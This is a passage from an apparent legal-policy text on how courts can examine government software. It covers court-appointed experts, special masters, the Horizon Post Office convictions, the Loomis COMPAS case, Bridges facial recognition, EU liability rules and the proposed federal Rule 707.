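Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge can appoint an expert witness, either someone the parties agree on or someone the judge chooses. The judge must tell the expert what to do, in writing or in front of the parties, and the expert must tell both sides what she finds.

A technical adviser helps the judge in private and gives no evidence. Hartman and Krevans (2013), in *Counsel Courts Keep*, describe how a federal appeals court limited this role in 1988. An adviser may act as a "sounding board" for the judge but may not look for facts outside the evidence in the case. Under those limits, an adviser could explain a formula already in evidence but could not obtain one from the supplier.

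The parties can't correct bad advice they never hear. In a 2000 dissent, federal appeals judge Tashima proposed that courts choose advisers openly, deal with any allegation of bias, and give the parties a report or a record of the advice. Two federal appeals courts have since adopted the proposal.

A special master takes over part of the judge's work under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Masters can hold hearings and require people to produce evidence. They report to the judge, who normally decides any disputed point afresh. The court in the Idaho budget case appointed a special master.

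| | Who receives the findings | Who may question the person | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert witness (Rule 706) | The judge and both sides | Both sides, under oath | The parties, in shares the judge sets; public funds in criminal cases |
| Technical adviser | Usually only the judge | Only the judge | No rule makes the parties pay |
| Special master (Rule 53) | The judge and both sides | The parties can object to the report | The parties |

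Masters are usually lawyers. A 2009 study of patent cases found that masters' technical training often stopped at a bachelor's degree, and that more than a third of masters dealt with discovery. A master is therefore better suited to deciding who may see a formula than to deciding whether it works. In the government's 1998 case against Microsoft, a federal appeals court said that a judge who needed help with difficult technology would do better to appoint an expert witness, because both sides could cross-examine the expert.

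### Why judges rarely appoint experts

The best figures on how often federal judges appoint experts date from 1988. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports a survey of all 537 active federal trial judges, done for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the 431 judges who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, about half of them only once. Yet 87% of those who answered a second question thought an appointed expert could help in some kinds of case.

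The researchers then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty said they saw an appointment as an extraordinary step, and 39 said they trusted the parties to present the evidence. Fourteen doubted they could find someone neutral, and 14 mentioned the difficulty of paying. Thirteen said judges often realise they need help only when the trial is about to begin.

Lawyers rarely ask for a court-appointed expert. The judge suggested the appointment in 54 of the 61 cases where the researchers knew who had suggested it. One judge said that a lawyer with a strong case ought to ask, because offering to accept any neutral expert's opinion is a powerful way to show confidence. A challenger who suspects that a tool is faulty could do this, and a supplier who is sure of its product would have trouble explaining a refusal.

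Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. Much has changed since 1988, including a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that made federal judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. But Hartman and Krevans still described appointments as rare twenty years later.

One judge told the researchers about a case that resembles a dispute over secret software. Families sued to stop construction of a school for children with disabilities because they believed it would stand on an earthquake fault. The defendants refused to allow tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled that the families had not proved their case, but thought this would be unfair and appointed an expert after the trial. The expert recommended tests, the judge ordered them, and the families lost because the results ruled out the danger.

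### How often judges follow the expert

Cecil and Willging also asked judges whether the outcome had matched the expert's advice. It matched in 51 of 58 cases and went against the advice in two, both of which the judge decided on legal grounds. In the other five, the expert had only explained the issues or had been one source among several. A challenger who gets an unfavourable report is therefore likely to lose.

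The figure doesn't prove that judges give up their own judgment. They mostly appoint an expert because the parties' experts contradict each other or one side has none, so the appointed expert's opinion is bound to count for a lot, and sometimes it will be right. In 21 of the 51 cases, the judges said this opinion was not the only factor, or not the most important one. But one judge called the expert "probably the most wonderful man I ever met", which suggests that personal admiration can play a part.

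Juries may defer to court-appointed experts as much as judges do. In one case, many workers claimed that conditions at work had harmed them, and a court-appointed doctor examined each of them. The jury followed the doctor's findings every time, whether they favoured the worker or the company. Laboratory experiments, however, have not found that jurors trust an appointed expert more than other experts. Most challenges to government decisions have no jury, so the judge's deference matters more.

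### Two neutral experts on one program

Neutral experts on specialised software are particularly hard to find. In 2015 police in Michigan found a pistol in a locked chest in the house of Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon who was not allowed to have a gun. The chest belonged to another man who lived there. The state police laboratory analysed DNA from the pistol with STRmix, the program whose makers let defendants see the code. STRmix calculated that the DNA was 49 million times more likely if Gissantaner had contributed to it than if he had not. But his share of the sample would have been only 7%, which is eight or nine cells.

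In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2019), a case in the Western District of Michigan, Judge Janet Neff held a two-day hearing in May 2018 but still thought the evidence too unclear to decide whether a jury should hear the STRmix result. She asked both sides to recommend an expert and appointed two, Michael Coble and Dan Krane, who wrote reports and testified in July 2019. Both thought STRmix was reliable in general, but Krane did not think it was reliable in this case. Neff excluded the result that October.

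The Sixth Circuit reversed Neff's decision in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Krane was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert and had already worked on the case for Gissantaner, as the government had told Neff. The appeal court held that she should not have treated Krane as independent, which left one neutral expert, who had found the result reliable. It also held that she had misapplied the test for scientific evidence, so it would probably have reversed her decision even if Krane had had no connection to the defence.

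Gissantaner's expert was Nathan Adams, who had also reviewed FST's code. Very few people know such software well enough to review it, and many of them have already worked for one side. A judge can at least ask about such work before appointing an expert. Rule 53 requires a special master to file a sworn statement before being appointed that discloses any conflict of interest, but Rule 706 does not require one from an expert witness.

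The appeal ruling also suggests that a neutral review can be useful in more than one case. To explain how DNA software works, the judges cited a special master's report from a Minnesota prosecution that had also involved STRmix.

### A permanent body in the Netherlands

Dutch administrative courts can turn to StAB, a foundation whose technical staff advise judges in disputes about the environment and planning, instead of searching for a new expert in every environmental case. The court tells the parties that it intends to appoint an expert and may let them say what they want investigated. The parties have to cooperate, and the court can hold a refusal against them. They receive the expert's report and have four weeks to comment on it in writing. The state pays for the expert.

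It is unclear whether StAB has ever examined a program's code. AERIUS, the nitrogen software, would be an obvious candidate for such a review. It uses about 80 flows of data, and no single document describes all its calculation rules. It also keeps coming up in court, including in a dispute over plans to extend the A15 motorway. *Noot bij ABRvS 5 april 2023* (Valkering, 2023) comments on the ruling in that case. One thorough review could save objectors in such cases from each paying for their own.

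Even with a permanent expert body, courts still face what Dutch scholars call the knowledge paradox, which is that judges who need an expert know too little to tell whether the expert is right (Ouwehand 2019, *Toetsing van deskundigenadvisering in de bestuurlijke fase*). Ouwehand also asks whether Dutch courts should appoint experts more often because of *Korošec v. Slovenia* (2015). In that case, the benefit authority refused a man a higher disability benefit based on opinions from its own medical panels, and the courts would not appoint an independent doctor. The European Court of Human Rights found this unfair. Someone could make a similar argument against an agency whose only evidence about its software comes from the supplier.

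### Current proposals

Around 2000, the American Association for the Advancement of Science ran a project, Court Appointed Scientific Experts, to make appointments easier. It found qualified scientists willing to help, so a judge could choose from a list. The judge still had to decide what the expert could see, who would pay and whether the parties would get a report. Hess (2001), in *Judges Cooperating with Scientists*, worried that the project would lead judges to use more private advisers, and suggested a rule giving the parties some of the rights they have under Rule 706.

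In their 2026 paper, Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges who must decide how much evidence a challenger can see:

1. The judge compares what each side has, including the model, data, records, computing power and expertise. The challenger gets nothing more if she can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the other side has.
2. The judge weighs the benefit of the access she wants against the risk to the other side. The judge then does the same for the least access that would let her reproduce the basis of her claim. Her request succeeds if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as good.
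3. The other side can offer something else, such as supervised testing, if it would be just as useful to her.

Suppose a judge rates the benefit of seeing a tool's source code at 8 and the risk at 4, a ratio of 2. The minimum in this case is a set of test queries, with a benefit of 6 and a risk of 2, a ratio of 3. The request for code fails because its ratio is lower, but the challenger can ask for the queries. A judge who doesn't understand the software will struggle to choose these numbers. The paper lists expertise among the things challengers lack, but it does not propose a court-appointed expert. Such an expert could help the judge with the first two steps, and at the third, a company might offer an inspection by a neutral expert. That inspection would be as useful to the challenger as the access she requested only if she could question the expert and see the answers.

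A neutral expert who works on a company's computers could lose test results and end up in a dispute over who was responsible. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine were deleted. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers had used the machine.

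The committee that drafts federal evidence rules has considered a different approach, a proposed Rule 707 that would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without a human expert. The American Bar Association called it redundant. The committee paused the draft and scheduled a meeting with technical experts and lawyers for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The rule would require judges to assess whether a program is reliable but would not give them anyone to help. It is also a rule for trials, which most people who challenge a benefit or visa decision never get.

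Other proposals aim to make judges and juries more knowledgeable. Brookings' *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation* recommends training judges and running pilot programmes. The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation* proposes juries with relevant knowledge and notes that Delaware has allowed special juries in complex civil cases since 1987. These changes would help judges and juries understand the evidence, but the supplier could still withhold it.

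None of these proposals would create a permanent body to test government software for the courts. StAB could be a model for one. A court would refer a tool to the body and order the agency and its supplier to hand over a working copy, the weights, the norm data and past results. The state would pay, and both sides would see the report and comment on it. The main difficulty would be keeping the body independent, because it would test the software of the government that funded it. An independent board could choose the staff, who could disclose any past work for suppliers.

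### Who chooses the questions

An honest expert with no conflicts of interest can still settle a disputed question without anyone noticing. Suppose a tool labels people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 200 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 200 |
| Of those, reoffended | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Of those, did not reoffend | 240 | 80 |
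| Everyone who did not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of them wrongly labelled | 48% | 10% |

The label means the same thing in both groups, in that 60% of the people who receive it reoffend. But the tool wrongly labels people who do not reoffend almost five times as often in group A. If the judge asks only whether the tool is biased, the expert has to choose between these measures and might not mention the choice in the report. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS was partly about which measure to use.

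The simplest safeguard is to let both sides draft the questions, so that the challenger's lawyer can ask for both figures. The expert can also send out a draft first, as three of the judges Cecil and Willging interviewed had requested, and revise it after reading what the parties' experts wrote. The parties can then cross-examine the expert, although the judges gave no sign that cross-examination had been rigorous in their cases.

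All these safeguards work best for people who already have some expert help, because a lawyer who doesn't know that there are two ways to measure bias won't ask for both. This weakens one of the best arguments for appointed experts, that they help people who can't afford their own. Thirteen of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert once did so because at least one side had offered no expert, typically because it could not pay. For someone in that position, a neutral expert is still much better than none, and would be more useful if a specialist spent a few hours advising that person on what to ask.

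If a poor challenger can pay a court-appointed expert only by winning, the expert has a reason to want her to win. American judges can avoid this by ordering the other side to pay in advance and dividing the cost when the case ends. This seems fair when the other side is a government agency, which chose the software and should want to know whether it works.

### An expert in Loomis's case

Suppose Judge Horne had appointed an expert when Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, Horne would probably have had to rely on a court's general power to obtain help. He would also have needed to order Northpointe to cooperate, because appointing an expert does not in itself give her access to anyone's files. The two sides could then have agreed on questions like these:

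| Question | What the expert would need |
|---|---|
| Did the program calculate Loomis's scores correctly from his recorded answers? | His answers, the weights and the version of the program that scored him |
| Did it count arrests on probation twice, and what would his scores be if it had counted them once? | The weights, the wording of the questions and the dates of his arrests |
| Did being male add points, or did it only determine whom the program ranked him against? | The weights and the norm data for each sex |
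| Where did the people in the norm data come from? | A description of how Northpointe collected the data |
| How often did people in Wisconsin with his scores reoffend, and did this vary by race? | The state's own scores and criminal records |

An answer to the third question would have settled a dispute that the Wisconsin Supreme Court left unresolved. Suppose the program added points for being male, and those points moved Loomis from the 64th percentile to the 75th for violence. Without them, he would have scored 7 out of 10 instead of 8, and if high risk started at 8, he would not have been in that group. If the expert had found that the program added no such points and only compared men with men, the state would have been right and Loomis could have dropped the complaint.

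She could not have answered the last question in time, because Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS so recently that few of the people it had scored would have been free long enough to show whether the predictions were right. She could have reported this, which would have been more informative than the Supreme Court's general warning.

Some questions would have fallen outside the court-appointed expert's role. Whether a judge may lawfully consider a defendant's sex is a legal question, and only Judge Horne could say how much the scores had influenced him.

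Horne could have made the report public, including the answers and the recalculated scores, and put the weights in a confidential annex. Loomis's lawyer and his expert, David Thompson, could have received the annex under a protective order. Thompson could then have checked the calculations and helped the lawyer question the court's expert. The state should have paid, since it had chosen the tool.

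Even a report in Loomis's favour might not have shortened his sentence, because a software expert could not have contradicted Horne's assurance that the scores had made no difference. But the Supreme Court justices would have had a report to answer their questions about COMPAS. Until Northpointe changed the program, other defendants in Wisconsin could also have used the findings about sex and the norm data, though not those about Loomis's arrests.

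Loomis would also have been taking a risk. If the expert had found that the program scored him correctly and treated men and women alike, Horne could have relied on the scores with more confidence, and Loomis could no longer have argued that nobody knew how they were produced.

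## Who must prove that the system works

Judge Horne could have required the state to prove that Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores were reliable, and ignored them if it could not. He would not have needed an expert, and nobody would have had to inspect the program's secret formula. The secrecy would have counted against the state, which chose the tool.

When evidence about a system is missing, for whatever reason, courts can put the burden of proof on the agency. Or they can draw an adverse inference, concluding that a party withheld evidence because it would have hurt that party's case. This inference makes sense only if the party could have produced the evidence, so it would not make sense against Houston's school district, which never had the scoring program.

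Many rules favour the agency instead. Australians had to disprove their Robodebt debts with old payslips, and Canadian courts presume that a visa officer read the whole file. In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that the computer was working.

### The Post Office and the computer presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that there was no reason to think misuse had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the record.

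In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained to the Commission that prosecutions of subpostmasters, who run local branches, might fail simply because the accounts did not meet "technical requirements".

After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had been operating correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defendant shows the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find evidence of a fault without access to the system.

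The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on computer evidence. One of them, Seema Misra, was eight weeks pregnant when a judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday.

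The truth came out largely through disclosure in a lawsuit against the Post Office by more than 500 subpostmasters, who obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had known of problems with Horizon and had not told the defendants. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

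A prosecution depends on how often a reported shortfall is real, so the fact that computers are usually right is not enough to justify the presumption. Suppose that in one year thefts occur at 20 of 10,000 branches, and the software detects them all and also reports false shortfalls at another 20. The software is correct for 99.8% of branches, but half of the 40 branches with a reported shortfall have lost nothing, and the Post Office investigates all 40.

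### The call for evidence and its result

The government asked for views on the presumption from January to April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records. It put text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts in the second group. Including breathalyser readouts there is doubtful, since a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement.

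In February 2026 several members of the House of Lords tried to restore section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the change, said the presumption in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the government was still evaluating the responses and wanted to avoid unintended consequences. Ministers in two successive governments had argued that a change would cause delays because almost every criminal case involves computer evidence.

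Section 69 was not a strong safeguard either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were reliable. The section was still in force in 1998, when the Post Office prosecuted a Northumberland woman. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told his colleagues that she had just received the letter overturning her conviction (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

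Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a new version that would have abolished the presumption and required court rules giving people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The Conservative front bench supported it. Judging by the speeches, the government had offered to change the rules of criminal procedure but leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch would make their case "without having proper access to the system". The presumption was still law more than a year after the call for evidence.

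The presumption matters less in ordinary disputes with agencies, because Parliament repealed the equivalent civil rule in 1995 without replacing it with a presumption, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. But a benefit claimant would face the presumption if the state prosecuted them for fraud using evidence from its own software.

### The school places in Gothenburg

A court can favour an automated system even when the law does not formally presume that the system works. In 2020 the Swedish city of Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to schools. The algorithm measured distance in a straight line, although a wide river divides the city, and hundreds of children received places a long journey from home.

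Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose child was affected, challenged the placements in court. The city replied that the algorithm was only a support tool. The court put the burden of proof on Kronblad, who did not have the code, and found that she had not shown the algorithm was at fault. In *When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms* (2024), Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring argue that the legal process helped keep the algorithm closed, because the court ruled without examining it.

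Suppose a city's program assigns a child to a school across the river that is 1 km away in a straight line but 6 km by road, when there is another school 2 km away on her own side. Her mother can prove the distances with a map, but the city can answer that other children had stronger claims to the school on her side. To show that the program was responsible, the mother needs to know how it measured distance, which the city could have told the court in one sentence. When one side can easily settle a question and the other can hardly settle it at all, putting the burden of proof on the second makes a wrong answer more likely.

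### Bridges and the duty to check

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, won a case against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. He knew no more about the software than Kronblad did. He argued, among other things, that the force had breached its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

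His expert, Anil Jain, could not say whether the software was biased without details of the faces its makers had used to train it. A witness from the supplier, NEC, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially confidential.

A lower court had rejected the claim in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, partly because it saw no clear evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2020. It held that the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent check, that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable bias. NEC, which made the software, might understandably want to keep details of it secret, but that did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. Having an officer look at each match before anyone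 acted on it was not enough.

Bridges had to prove only that the police had not checked whether the software discriminated, and the force's own evidence showed that they had not. A challenger in Britain can therefore ask an agency what it did to test a tool for bias, and an answer such as "the supplier assured us" will help her case. But the duty requires only proper enquiries, and an agency that makes them may go on using the tool.

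The court never found out whether the software was biased. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the stricter settings, but the software wrongly matched Black people more often at looser ones. Future challengers can ask which setting the police used.

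### European presumptions against the secretive party

In a 1989 equality case, the EU's top court considered Danfoss, a Danish employer whose pay system was so opaque that workers could not tell why they earned what they did. Because of this, and because women earned less than men on average, the court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The EU's race equality directive, which covers social security and health care, also shifts the burden of proof once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. A benefits claimant would still need figures on how the tool treats different groups, which she might get through a freedom-of-information request.

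The new Product Liability Directive goes further. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

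Article 10 says what follows if the defendant refuses. The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But the court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

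The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, so a company with a sound product has a reason to disclose its files.

Few people challenging government decisions will be able to use the directive. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for a refused visa, a stopped benefit or a longer sentence. The claim is also normally against the manufacturer or another company in the supply chain, rather than the agency that used the product. Software already in service stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. The strongest claim might come from someone who was injured in a fall while alone after a new tool cut their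 home-care hours, as a tool did in Arkansas.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that fitted such decisions better. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system, including a public authority that used one, to disclose evidence. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached the relevant duty of care. National law would have determined which kinds of harm were covered. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

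### A right to test, with a penalty for missing records

Stewart would shift the burden to the organisation before anyone sues. After an adverse decision, the person could submit altered versions of her case as test queries. The organisation would have to run them on the model version that made the decision, keep logs for three years, and bear the burden of proof if evidence was missing.

Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 where the cut-off is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Because this would change the result, she has grounds for appeal, and the employer must explain why the year matters. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for appeal, even if the result stayed the same. Maria doesn't need a lawyer for any of this.

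An accurate system would sometimes fail such a test. Suppose each altered version has a 2% chance of crossing the cut-off for a legitimate reason, independently of the others. Someone who used all 50 permitted queries would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that crosses it. Stewart answers that a changed result only obliges the organisation to justify itself and does not reverse the decision. That is reasonable, but an agency that makes a million decisions a year would have to write many justifications.

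Stewart's rule penalises missing records more harshly than existing American law does. When a party to a federal civil suit loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. A Canadian visa office that deletes its spreadsheets every evening to protect privacy would probably avoid that instruction, but under Stewart's rule it would have to prove its case without the spreadsheets.

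### Proposed Rule 707

A court can also refuse to admit software output until someone proves it is reliable, as the proposed Rule 707 would require in American federal trials. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) worried that a party could avoid the standard for expert testimony by offering the output without an expert, for example by having someone who only ran the software present a facial recognition match.

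The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Others thought it too early for a rule. LexVisio reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the phrase "machine-generated" would cover GPS data and surveillance footage. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to the related complaint that the rule would invite parties to do without experts, writing that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Even the national association of criminal defence lawyers, whose clients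 stood to benefit, asked for a pause (NACDL, 2026).

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert. In the accompanying note, the committee told judges to consider whether the training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side had received enough information about how it worked. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually find its reliability unproved, unless the party can show a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

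The committee did not publish this version for comment. It planned to ask at its October meeting with technical experts whether a rule was needed, and no new proposal appears to have followed. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who writes that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is at least three years from taking effect.

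Bellin would instead apply the hearsay rule, which generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said, to an AI system's statements. Lord Arbuthnot made a similar point about computer evidence in the British debate. The committee thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for it is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the hearsay rules already have a well-developed way of sorting statements that a court should admit from those it should exclude.

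None of this would have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Parole boards and benefit hearings generally do not follow them either.

### What the challenger saves and what she doesn't learn

When the agency has to prove that the system works, a challenger doesn't need years of discovery, an expert or a protective order. The agency can also prove its case more cheaply, because it can spread the cost over many decisions. If a thorough validation study costs £200,000 and the tool makes 20,000 decisions before the agency has to repeat it, the study costs £10 a decision, while a single claimant would have to pay the full £200,000.

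But a validation study would not settle an individual case, so an agency should also have to show that it entered the person's facts correctly and that the program calculated the person's score as designed. This is easy to show for simple rules like those of the Spanish electricity discount. For a large model, an agency might be unable to prove that a result was right even when it was, and a rule that strictly required such proof would push the agency back to relying on officials' intuition.

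An agency that knows its software has a fault affecting thousands of people may also prefer to lose one case by offering no evidence, so that it can keep the fault to itself. The Australian government did much the same when it reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero. In Gothenburg, reversing the burden of proof might have won Kronblad's case, but the other parents would still have needed to know about the straight lines.
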